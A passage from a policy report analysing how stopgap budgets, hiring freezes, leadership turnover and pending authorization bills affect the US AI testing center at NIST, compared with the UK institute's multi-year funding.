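At the stopgap rate of $11.0 million a year, the center has about $0.92 million a month. At $28.0 million a year, it would have $2.33 million a month, so each month of delay leaves it with about $1.42 million less.

Suppose that the full-year law arrives after four months, at the end of January 2027, and provides everything the administration asked for. By then the center will have had $3.7 million instead of the $9.3 million it had planned on, a shortfall of $5.7 million. It will have $24.3 million for the remaining eight months, or $3.0 million a month. To spend its budget within the year, it would have to increase its monthly spending almost immediately to more than three times the old rate. The table repeats the calculation for longer delays.

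| Full-year law takes effect | Withheld by then | Left for the rest of the year | Monthly rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of January (4 months) | $5.7 million | $24.3 million | $3.0 million |
| End of February (5 months) | $7.1 million | $23.4 million | $3.3 million |
| End of March (6 months) | $8.5 million | $22.5 million | $3.8 million |
| Never (stopgap for the full year) | $17.0 million | None | $0.9 million |

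The current stopgap lasts 72 days, through December 11, and withholds about $3.4 million. The center will eventually get the money unless the delay lasts a full year. Because the account has no expiry date, NIST could carry some of the money past September 30 into fiscal 2028 and build up more gradually, although a large unspent balance would make the next request for an increase harder to defend.

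The stopgap sets a rate for NIST's whole research account, although these figures were calculated as if the center had its own. That rate is higher than either proposal for fiscal 2027. Under the stopgap, NIST's laboratory programs are funded at $843.9 million a year, compared with $729.2 million in the administration's request. Over four months, that gives NIST about $38 million more for its labs than the administration wants, almost seven times the amount the center is waiting for.

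The law leaves NIST some room to use part of that money to start the center's expansion early. Larger runs of existing tests would probably escape the ban on new work, and the $10 million ceiling comes from a statement that is not law. But the stopgap calls for limited spending, and OMB controls apportionment. NIST's leaders also know that the full-year total could fall to about $725 million. If it does, and they have spent at the higher rate until January, they will have to cut more deeply afterward. Most budget officers are cautious and would hold the money back. A delay in the center's growth would therefore be partly NIST's own choice or OMB's.

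### Which spending can catch up

Computing is the easiest thing to buy late. If the center has not spent its allowance for model usage by January, it can run more tests in February. It can also buy software licenses and ordinary equipment late. NIST can extend an existing contract, or sign one with a small first stage and an option to buy more once the full-year funding law passes. The supplier may charge for keeping a team available.

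Hiring cannot catch up in this way. The average federal hire takes about 100 days from the manager's request to the first day of work. Suppose the center wanted 40 more testers at a full cost of $250,000 each per year, which would use $10 million of the $17.0 million increase. If it began recruiting on October 1, they would start in early January and provide about 29 person-years of work by the end of September. If it had to wait until February 1, they would start in mid-May and provide about 16. The delay would save roughly $3.4 million in salaries, which the center could spend on computing, but it would lose nearly half of the new testers' time in the first year. Hiring 80 people in February would not solve this, because the same few managers would have to interview and train them, and half would be surplus by the following year.

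Security clearances take even longer for anyone who will work with classified findings, and a secure room must be designed, built and approved before staff can use it. The steps in both processes have to happen in order, and tripling the monthly budget does little to speed them up.

Late funding can also delay new tests. A cyber range like the UK institute's hardest one takes about five months to build, so a project that begins on October 1 is ready at the start of March, and one that begins on February 1 is ready at the start of July. In 2026, five frontier launches fell between those two completion dates. A center whose new range was late would have had to test all five models with older tasks, some of which the models could already complete. A four-month funding delay could therefore make the test of a particular model worse, but only if the center had been ready to start on October 1.

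Competitive contracts fall in between. Staff can write the requirements and collect bids during a stopgap, so they can sign a contract soon after the full-year law passes. They often hesitate to ask for bids, though, because bidders spend money preparing them and the funds may never come.

### What research on stopgaps has found

Late budgets are so common that researchers have few normal years for comparison. Since fiscal 1977, Congress has passed all of its regular spending bills on time for only four years, most recently fiscal 1997. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects of late budgets in *Continuing Resolutions* (2009). It did case studies of six agencies in three departments: the Food and Drug Administration, the Administration for Children and Families, the Federal Bureau of Investigation, the Bureau of Prisons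 and the two agencies that run health care and benefits for veterans. GAO staff interviewed officials and reviewed budget documents and spending data.

All six agencies reported inefficiencies, most commonly delayed hiring and repeated paperwork. Staff had to issue several short contracts or grants where one would have been enough. Officials said that without the stopgap they would have hired sooner for jobs that included inspecting food and drugs and analyzing intelligence. After long stopgaps, they had to rush to spend their money in the remaining months.

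Only a few agencies could estimate this cost in dollars. The Bureau of Prisons reported that a delayed contract for one prison added about $5.4 million to construction costs. The veterans' health agency estimated that a one-month stopgap cost over $1 million in lost productivity at its medical facilities, plus more than $140,000 in extra work for its central contracting office. These sums are small relative to the agencies' budgets, since the veterans' health agency alone was spending tens of billions of dollars a year. If the center lost time in the same proportion, the loss would be trivial.

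The comparison is not quite fair to the center, though, because a hospital system under a stopgap mostly continues the previous year's work, while the center is supposed to more than double. The finding on hiring is more relevant, because most of an increase would pay for new posts, and agencies put those off first.

Much of GAO's evidence is what officials told its auditors, and officials have an obvious interest in getting money earlier. The study covered six agencies, too few to separate the effect of a late budget from other causes of slow federal hiring. None of the agencies had to complete a task within a few weeks set by an outside company, so the study cannot show whether stopgap funding would make a testing body miss the chance to test a model.

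Agencies also adapt. In a 2021 report on the Defense Department, GAO found that officials had adopted practices for managing under stopgap funding, such as planning some activities for later in the year. They now expect the budget to be late and do not schedule important new contracts for the autumn. The center can delay a building project or a large purchase in the same way, but it cannot arrange for developers to release their models after January.

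### Whether a prompt $10 million would be enough

A simpler explanation for the center's difficulties is that $10 million is too little, regardless of when it arrives. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the center's allocation at about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. A developer that prefers one federal tester to many state regulators has its own reasons to ask for this, but it also knows what testing a frontier model involves.

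At a full cost of $250,000 a person, $11.0 million would pay for 44 people and leave nothing for computing, contractors or secure facilities. The UK institute has more than twice that many technical staff. If the center divided its entire budget among the 16 or more frontier launches of 2026, it would have less than $700,000 for each, and that money would also have to cover its other duties.

The size of the center's budget affects its spending much more than whether the money arrives on time. If the center got its $28.0 million six months late and never caught up, it would spend $0.92 million a month until the end of March and $2.33 million a month after that. Its total for the year would be $19.5 million, 77 percent more than an $11.0 million budget that arrived on October 1. Even if Congress didn't pass the increase until August, the center would spend more than it would under a flat budget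 passed on time, though the margin would be small.

A late budget also matters little when funding is flat, because a stopgap at last year's rate provides the same monthly amount as the full-year law would. That was roughly the center's position in fiscal 2026, apart from the shutdown. That winter's stopgap kept NIST's labs as a whole near $857 million a year, more than the $707.2 million the administration had requested. Delay did hold back growth in fiscal 2024, when the center was new and had no earlier rate to fall back on, and it is doing so again in fiscal 2027. The fiscal 2025 increase was lost partly because the budget was late and partly because the president changed.

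The center can still do some work quickly on its small budget, as its one-week reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 show. But with so few people, it probably has to choose between models more often, and outsiders can't tell whether it left a model out or reached it too late.

Some in Congress agree that the sum is too low. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a bill before the House would authorize $20 million a year. A withdrawn amendment, listed by House Science Committee Republicans, would have raised this to $100 million. Others hope that the center's new, informal reporting line to the White House will bring it more money, according to ABC News, though critics fear that the center will lose its independence as a result. Even if Congress grants the full $28.0 million, the center will have only about a third of the UK institute's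 budget.

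## Hiring freezes, dismissals and departures at the US center

The center also needs permission to hire, and staff who are willing to stay. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has frozen federal hiring, dismissed new employees, paid others to leave and repeatedly changed who runs the center. The table lists these events beside the state of NIST's budget at the time.

| Date | Event | NIST's budget at the time |
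|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | Trump freezes federal hiring | Stopgap |
| January 28, 2025 | Federal staff receive the first offer of paid resignation | Stopgap |
| March 3, 2025 | NIST dismisses 73 probationary employees | Stopgap |
| October 15, 2025 | Hiring committees replace the freeze | Shutdown |
| April 2026 | The center's new director lasts four days; a second takes over | Full-year law |
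| June 2026 | News breaks that officials have halted the center's public reports | Full-year law |
| July 20, 2026 | The second director resigns | Full-year law |
| October 2026 | The White House plans to take over three senior officials | Stopgap |

The events of 2025 all happened during a stopgap budget or a shutdown. The stopgap kept NIST's laboratory funding at the previous year's level, so the late budget created no shortfall that would have forced NIST to cut staff. The leadership changes in 2026 came while NIST had a full-year budget.

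### How the freeze worked

Trump's order of January 20, 2025, barred agencies from filling any civilian post that was vacant at noon that day or creating new ones. He exempted posts in immigration enforcement, national security and public safety, and the Office of Personnel Management could grant further exceptions. He extended the freeze in April and again in July, so it lasted almost nine months. The center had a plausible claim to the national security exemption, since it tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. But its evaluations are unclassified, and senior Commerce officials would have had to argue for the exemption. No public record seems to show whether they did.

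A hiring freeze leaves a center's budget intact but keeps empty posts empty, even if one of them belonged to the only person who knew how to run a particular test. A budget cut usually lets managers decide what to give up, so they might cancel a contract and keep every tester. If the center had ten vacancies that would have cost $250,000 a year each, it would have saved about $1.8 million over the 268 days of the freeze. NIST's research money does not expire, so the center could have kept the savings or spent them on computing, but it could not have used them to hire a tester.

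The freeze applied to agencies regardless of how they were funded. It covered the Patent and Trademark Office, another Commerce agency, which is funded by fees from applicants. A testing body with a five-year budget or its own fee income would therefore have needed the same exemption as the center.

In February 2025 Trump ordered agencies to plan to hire no more than one person for every four who left, with exceptions for areas such as public safety. At that ratio, a unit of 40 that lost eight people in a year could hire two and would end the year with 34. The ratio applies to a whole agency, however, so an agency can let a favored unit hire more if others hire fewer. On October 15 he replaced the freeze with a system in which a committee of senior officials in each agency approves new hires under a yearly staffing plan. This is looser than a freeze, but it adds another approval to a hiring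 process that already takes about 100 days.

By the following spring, the center was recruiting again. On March 3, Smith (2026) reported in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* that it was looking for AI experts who wanted to work there. In a presentation later that month, NIST officials asked the agency's outside advisers how to recruit talented AI researchers faster (NIST, 2026), which suggests that hiring was still difficult.

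### Dismissals and buyouts

On February 19, 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of its semiconductor program. The cuts would have affected about 15 percent of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that some employees received verbal notice the same day, although officials had not decided how many people to dismiss.

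The planned cuts targeted employees in their probationary period, usually the first year in a federal job. Agencies can dismiss these employees with little process, and they have few rights of appeal. Such cuts are especially dangerous for young organizations because a larger share of their staff are recent hires. Fortune (2025) warned that the cuts might be fatal to the center because most of its staff were still on probation.

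The actual cut was much smaller. NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on March 3, about 2 percent of its workforce. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the semiconductor offices and none were technical staff, so the center's testers seem to have kept their jobs. A federal court in California had recently ruled that OPM lacked the authority to order other agencies to fire people, which may have helped shorten the list. However, one affected employee, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025), concluded that NIST did not think the ruling applied to it.

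Late funding had made the center more vulnerable. It opened in November 2023 but did not get its first money until March 2024. If hiring took about 100 days, people recruited with that money would have started around June 2024 and stayed on probation until June 2025. If the money had come with the launch, the first recruits could have started in February 2024 and finished their probationary year just before the dismissals. An earlier budget might have protected a few people, though NIST spared the technical staff anyway.

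A freeze is also harder on a new body than on an established one, because most of the new body's planned posts are still empty and it can neither fill them nor replace people who leave. The center was part of a wider federal drive to recruit AI specialists. Lawfare notes that the Biden administration had hired 250 by October 2024 and planned to hire more than 500 between September 2024 and September 2025. The freeze came about four months into that period.

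The administration also let most federal employees resign from January 28, 2025 and keep drawing their salaries until September 30, usually without working. About 75,000 accepted this first offer, and the Commerce Department made another that spring. The head of NIST's Computer Security Division was among those who left, along with several colleagues whose expertise overlapped with the center's cyber testing. An agency that accepted a resignation in February kept paying the salary for seven months, so the offer saved little money in fiscal 2025. The hiring freeze also prevented the agency from filling the post. The offer appealed most to people who could easily find another job, as AI testers can.

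In April 2025 Trump changed the rules so that employees lose their jobs at the end of probation unless their agency certifies that keeping them serves the public interest. Previously, employees who completed probation stayed unless their agency acted to remove them. Anyone the center recruits in 2026 therefore needs approval both to start and to stay after probation.

NIST does not seem to publish a headcount for the center, so it is unclear how many people the center has lost since January 2025. ABC News mentions departures but gives no number. Transformer's mid-2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports only that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the center.

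### Ways around a freeze

Agencies have several ways to hire specialists quickly, but most don't exempt a post from a hiring freeze. Direct-hire authority, which OPM granted to every agency for several AI occupations in December 2023, lets an agency offer someone a job without ranking all the applicants. This can save weeks, but the agency still needs permission to fill the post. A term appointment, which typically lasts from one to four years, suits a researcher who wants a short spell in government and a center unsure of its future budget, but it needs the same permission because it is a federal post.

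Borrowing people is more promising. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows a university or nonprofit to lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, extendable to four. The employee can stay on the home institution's payroll while the agency reimburses some or all of the salary, so the agency doesn't have to create a post. The National Science Foundation has long relied on such loans and has paid for some scientists who earned more than the federal maximum. Private companies cannot take part, so the center could borrow a professor this way but not an engineer from OpenAI.

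Trump's order prohibited agencies from using contractors to get around the hiring freeze, though work under existing contracts could continue. The center also relies on partners who bring their own tests. NIST's March 2026 presentation lists agreements with the evaluator METR, the research organization RAND, Carnegie Mellon University and others, some of which give the center access to private benchmarks. The center also leads a task force on AI and national security whose members include the Energy Department and the National Security Agency (NSA). Such partners can supply a good biology test, for instance, but someone at the center still has to run it on an unreleased model, and the developer may not want outsiders to see that model.

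### Federal pay and company pay

The top salary for most federal employees is $197,200 in 2026. An agency can add a recruitment bonus of up to 25 percent, but total annual pay generally cannot exceed about $250,000. AI companies often advertise research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, and stock awards can be worth much more. According to press reports, OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, more than seven times the top federal salary.

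Shares create a second problem. Federal employees commit a crime if they work on a matter that affects their own financial interests, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for the center generally has to sell any Anthropic shares or stay out of tests of the company's models. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly.

The center has attracted skilled staff despite the pay limits. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, and Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. People who accept such a large pay cut probably do so because they think the work matters, and they may leave quickly if their superiors ignore it.

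A larger or longer-term budget would not raise these limits. With $28.0 million a year, the center could hire more people at federal salaries, but it could not match a company's offer to any of them.

### Three heads in four months

The center lost its first director in early February 2025, shortly before the reports of mass dismissals. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead it. Officials ousted him after four days, according to a letter to Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (Khanna, 2026). The department described a change of mind rather than a dismissal. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department selected someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining.

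Politics is the most likely reason for Burns's removal. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. Transformer reports that the White House intervened to remove Burns, partly because of hostility toward Anthropic. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Few people have tested frontier models without working for a company that makes them, so the episode may also have discouraged other candidates.

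The second choice was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned after three months, during which there were four frontier launches. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary. In its April statement, the department had not mentioned this and had praised Fall as the leader the center needed. Johnson points out in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that Fall left just as the White House was giving the center's tests a larger role in judging new models.

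Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting head. He had become director of NIST only three weeks earlier and now holds both jobs. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. Sixteen weeks later, on November 8, ABC News reported that the center still had no permanent director. An acting head can approve tests and sign agreements, but recruits and developers can't be sure the next director will have the same priorities.

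### The halt in published reports

On May 5, 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the government had signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the details from its website without explanation, according to Transformer.

In June, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to pause its public reports on models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. The pause was to last while the government carried out an executive order that Trump had signed on June 2. Officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, which is a reasonable ground for keeping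 some results private. The order created a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. It also told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

Members of Congress from both parties objected. On June 30, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked that the center be free to publish where possible, arguing that its reports help American researchers and warn businesses about flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). On August 13, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the halt and to explain why the center's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda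 and censorship. In its own AI plan, the administration had told the center to study both and to publish "as appropriate".

The halt was partial. NIST's list of the center's publications includes an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that came out a week after the Journal's story. It also includes the joint report with the UK institute on Kimi K3, an item on GLM-5.3 (a Chinese model from August), and draft guidance open for comment until February 2027. The center's reports had concentrated on Chinese models even before June, so the halt mainly removed the prospect of reports on American ones.

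The center seems to have kept evaluating frontier models, according to two people familiar with its role who spoke to Transformer. But its findings, though timely, seem to have made little difference when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The center had apparently tested the model in question days before it went offline, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. Transformer found that senior officials and business leaders with access to the president largely settled the matter among themselves.

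### The move toward the White House

In October 2026, news broke that three of the center's senior officials would report to two White House officials, Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the change to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to the people making AI decisions.

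According to a November 8 Associated Press report carried by ABC News, critics of the arrangement worry that the White House is politicizing judgments on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials could change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others expect the center to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

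The critics have the better evidence so far, because the official who helped to halt the center's reports became one of the two people its senior staff were to answer to. Whether the move will bring more money is harder to assess. The administration asked for $28.0 million in April, six months before news of the move, so the move cannot have prompted the request, although Lutnick invited the two White House officials at about the same time. The center's closeness to the White House may also not last. By November 20 the Pentagon's chief information officer had replaced Cairncross, according to *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

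### What a longer budget could have protected

Even if Congress had given the center five years of money in 2024, Trump could still have frozen hiring, NIST could have dismissed probationary employees, and the White House could have removed Burns and stopped the reports, because none of those decisions depended on an annual vote. The center does have some multi-year money. Transformer reports that it received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for computer projects. The loan raised the center's resources for the year to about $15 million but did not keep a director in place.

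Longer-term funding would have helped with recruitment. The center could have offered more permanent posts in 2024, and candidates in early 2026 would have had one less reason to hesitate after a year of freezes and a shutdown. The center might also have hired sooner that spring, when officials were still reviewing NIST's spending plan. The gains would have been modest because the pay limits and hiring committees would have remained.

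Congress could restrict the executive more directly by setting a minimum staff level in law. It did this for the Border Patrol in the 2010s, requiring at least 21,370 agents. The agency fell short for years because it could not recruit people as fast as they left.

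## Bills to write the US center into law

FedScoop notes that Congress has never formally authorized the US center. The Commerce Department created and renamed it, and a future secretary could close it. Three measures from 2026 would authorize it by law.

| Measure | Yearly sum for the center | Experts on special pay | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House bill) | $20 million, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Up to 15 | Five years after enactment |
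| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (House discussion draft) | $100 million, fiscal 2027 to 2029, plus fees | No cap | Three years after enactment |
| Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (Senate bill) | None named | Wider hiring authority in a separate section | None for the center |

### The House Science Committee bill

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on June 18 with cosponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later.

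The committee worked from a revised text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). It would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST and three months to appoint a director. (One line of the text still has the old name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

The center already performs most of the duties. Its staff would sign voluntary agreements with developers, run classified or unclassified tests for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, evaluate American and foreign models, and help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards. The director would have no power to regulate. Nobody could publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the developer's activity.

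The bill would let the director publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate", a power relevant to the halt in public reports that began the same month. But the secretary would still appoint the director, and the bill would not protect a director from removal, so officials who wanted to stop a report could still pressure or replace the director. The bill would at least entitle the director to join White House discussions of AI policy and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

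The provision on "critical technical experts" may be the most useful. The secretary could hire up to 15 of them outside the normal federal rules on appointments and pay, at salaries up to the vice president's, which is about $290,000 in 2026. That is roughly $90,000 above the usual federal limit and close to the base salaries that AI companies advertise. Paying all 15 the maximum would cost about $4.4 million a year, or 22 percent of the $20 million.

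The center could also hire any number of people on ordinary terms, if it had the money and permission. The administration's fiscal 2027 request includes 34 new posts for AI work at NIST, according to the House Science Committee's briefing paper. The special pay could cover fewer than half of them.

The bill would authorize money for the center through fiscal 2032, but the center's legal basis would end five years after enactment. If the president signed the bill on January 1, 2027, that basis would end three months into fiscal 2032, even though the bill would authorize money for the full year. The bill is meant to make the center more secure, but it would also set an end date, which the center does not have now.

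### The withdrawn amendments

Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" for the center's duties and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. According to Roll Call, he acknowledged that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required" and expected to have a better idea when the bill was ready for the House floor. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the cap of 15 experts, again because nobody yet knew the right number.

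Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, supported the increases in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* and suggested that the center should perhaps get more than the amendments proposed. But he did not want the sum to endanger the bill's progress, and he promised to work with the sponsors on the number. The $20 million is best read as a placeholder, since the chairman and the sponsor both thought it too low but sent it forward anyway.

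Another withdrawn amendment, from the Democrat Zoe Lofgren, would have authorized appropriations and the reimbursement of loans, according to House Science Committee Republicans. She presumably had in mind the center's $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. The amendments that passed added work but no funding. They cover standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models reach their outputs, and assessments of AI systems that do AI research on their own.

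### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Three weeks before the committee vote, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had circulated a much larger discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft does authorize $100 million for the center in each of fiscal 2027, 2028 and 2029, and any money appropriated would remain available until spent.

The $100 million would have to pay for much more work than the committee's $20 million, so it isn't a fair measure of how far the smaller sum falls short. The draft lists 27 duties for the center, compared with seven in the committee's text before amendments. Besides testing, the center would license private auditors to check frontier developers, review the auditors' findings and refer possible violations to the attorney general. It would also receive reports of serious safety incidents.

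The draft would also let the center charge fees to the licensed auditors and to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The director could spend the fees without an appropriation, up to the cost of the center's work. This is the only provision in the three measures that could bring in money without an annual vote. The director would first have to set the fees through a formal rule, with public notice and comment. Such rules often take a year or more, and the center's authority would expire after three years.

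The draft is also more controversial because it would override state laws. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a three-year block on state laws related to AI development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A member who wants a well-funded testing center and also wants to keep California's AI laws would have to choose. The committee's bill avoids that conflict, which probably helps explain the unanimous vote.

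### The Senate bill and progress since June

Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced the Senate's older version, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, on February 26 with one more senator from each party. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill would establish the center within NIST but does not specify its funding. The senators put more weight on voluntary standards, test methods and a consortium of companies and researchers than on testing particular frontier models. If both chambers passed their bills, negotiators would still have to agree on the center's main purpose and its budget.

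None of the House measures moved quickly after June. In early August, Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, still listed the committee vote as the latest action on the AI Security and Innovation Act. On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues turned part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes audits, incident reports and a single national standard, but does not mention a budget for the center. By early September, the bill had only been referred to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page. In mid-September, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon.

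Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will die. The previous attempts both died this way after winning committee approval, so a committee vote is a poor guide to whether a bill will become law. The House Science Committee approved a similar bill on September 11, 2024, and the committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) page lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the bill's supporters. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a version of the Young-Cantwell bill by voice vote that year, according to MeriTalk. Sponsors often do better by attaching a small bill to a large one that has to pass. Congress enacted the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which the House bill would amend, as part of that year's defense authorization.

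### What an authorization would change

An authorization would prevent a Commerce secretary from abolishing the center alone. It would also set the center's duties in law, so a new secretary who disliked testing could neglect the work but not formally drop it. The hiring powers, at least those for the 15 experts, would be useful from the first day, but a hiring freeze might still block them. The bill would allow the secretary to hire experts without requiring it, and a president could probably order the secretary not to.

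None of this would fund the center. If the House bill became law tomorrow, the center would still be on stopgap funding of about $11.0 million a year, and any truly new duty might have to wait for a full-year appropriation. Under another House bill, H.R. 8516, NIST's director would establish the center "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text that Bill Sponsor reproduces. A statute can also remain in force after Congress stops funding the body it created, as happened with the Office of Technology Assessment after 1995.

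The center does not need an authorization to receive money. Congress has funded it without one since 2024, and the Congressional Budget Office has counted more than $500 billion a year in appropriations for programs whose authorizations had expired. House rules let a member object to an appropriation that has no authorization or exceeds the authorized amount, but the House usually waives those rules. The center's money is also a small part of NIST's research account, so it would be hard for a member to object to it alone.

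The authorized sum mainly gives the center's supporters a figure to cite when appropriators divide up the budget, and a low figure can work against them. The House bill would authorize $20 million. Two months earlier, the administration had requested $27 million for the center according to the House Science Committee's briefing paper, or $28.0 million according to NIST. A member who wanted to refuse the full request could point out that the center's own supporters had asked for at least $7 million less.

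### What NIST received under the CHIPS and Science Act

Congress has already tried multi-year funding targets for NIST. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized steadily rising sums for NIST's research account over five years. The table compares those sums with what Congress provided. The last column excludes earmarks because NIST cannot spend that money on its own laboratories. The figures for fiscal 2025 to 2027 come from the House Science Committee's briefing paper.

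| Fiscal year | Authorized | Appropriated, with earmarks | Appropriated, without earmarks | Share of authorized sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.98 billion | $0.95 billion | $0.89 billion | 91% |
| 2024 | $1.05 billion | $1.08 billion | $0.86 billion | 82% |
| 2025 | $1.12 billion | $0.86 billion | $0.86 billion | 76% |
| 2026 | $1.20 billion | $1.25 billion | $0.84 billion | 70% |
| 2027 (request) | $1.28 billion | $0.73 billion | $0.73 billion | 57% |

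Congress exceeded the target in 2024 and 2026 if earmarks are included, so a member could truthfully claim to have fully funded NIST research in those years. But NIST's own laboratories fell further behind every year. From 2023 to 2026 they received about $0.9 billion, or roughly a fifth, less than the law authorized.

The authorized sums grew by about 7 percent a year, while the laboratories' actual funding shrank. Less than a year after passing the act, Congress agreed to limits on total spending for fiscal 2024 and 2025, which left little room for the authorized growth. The laboratories might have received even less without the authorized sums, but those sums were not binding.

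The same act directly appropriated about $50 billion for the Commerce Department's semiconductor programs, in installments through fiscal 2026, so those programs did not have to wait for the annual spending bills. Congress chose to provide several years of money for chip factories but not for NIST's laboratories.

If the center received 70 percent of its authorized amount, the 2026 share, a $20 million authorization would provide $14 million and a $100 million authorization $70 million. This is only a rough guide, because a small unit can fare much better than the account that funds it, and the administration wants to expand the center while cutting the laboratories around it.

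### Whether to fix a figure now

The main argument for a fixed multi-year figure is that it helps with planning. A director who expects $100 million a year can design secure rooms, start tests that take months to build and tell recruits that their jobs should last. But this works only if people believe the money will arrive, and NIST's experience gives them little reason to. The remedy is to provide actual funding along with the figure. The fee account in the Obernolte-Trahan draft would do that for part of the budget, if the director finished the fee rule in time.

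The case against naming a sum is that any figure chosen in 2026 will soon be wrong. The House bill would keep the sum at $20 million for six years. At 3 percent inflation, $20 million in the last year would buy about what $17 million buys in the first. Changes in testing could affect the center's needs far more, in either direction. Newer models can make each test run cheaper, as they did on the UK institute's hardest cyber range, but testing them also means paying for harder tests. Obernolte was right that nobody knew the correct amount in June, and he will not know by the time of a floor vote what the center will need in 2031.

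Two provisions in the House bill could help keep the figure current, but both are weak. Under the first, the secretary "may" study the center's powers and recommend funding levels, with no deadline for starting. The second would require the secretary to report each year on the center's budget and staffing gaps, within 90 days of the president's budget request. In 2026 that deadline would have fallen in July, two months after the House Appropriations Committee voted on NIST's money. The report would go to the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, which do not decide appropriations.

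A better version would require the study every year and have it sent to the appropriators before they write their bills. Congress could then authorize a minimum amount for the center plus "such sums as may be necessary", a phrase it has used in many other laws, so that an outdated number would not limit the center's funding.

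## The UK institute and its multi-year settlements

Ministers created the UK institute by announcement and have funded it through four main commitments. Like the US center, it was never established by law, but its budget is about eight times as large.

| Announced | Commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute | Start-up money |
| November 2023 | Funding at the 2024–25 level every year | To the end of the decade, if still needed |
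| June 2025 | £240 million | Probably 2026–27 to 2029–30 |
| October 2026 | A further £120 million | Announced as a total |

### From the taskforce to the 2025 spending review

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government gave the taskforce £100 million in April 2023, before it had hired its staff. Two months later, the science department still employed only one full-time researcher on frontier AI. The US center, by contrast, opened four months before it received its first funding.

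When Sunak launched the institute that November, his government promised to hold its funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as it could show a continuing need. The promise was not binding, and Labour could have dropped it after winning the election eight months later. The new government kept the institute, but in October 2024 it set departments' budgets for only one more year, 2025–26, while it prepared a longer review.

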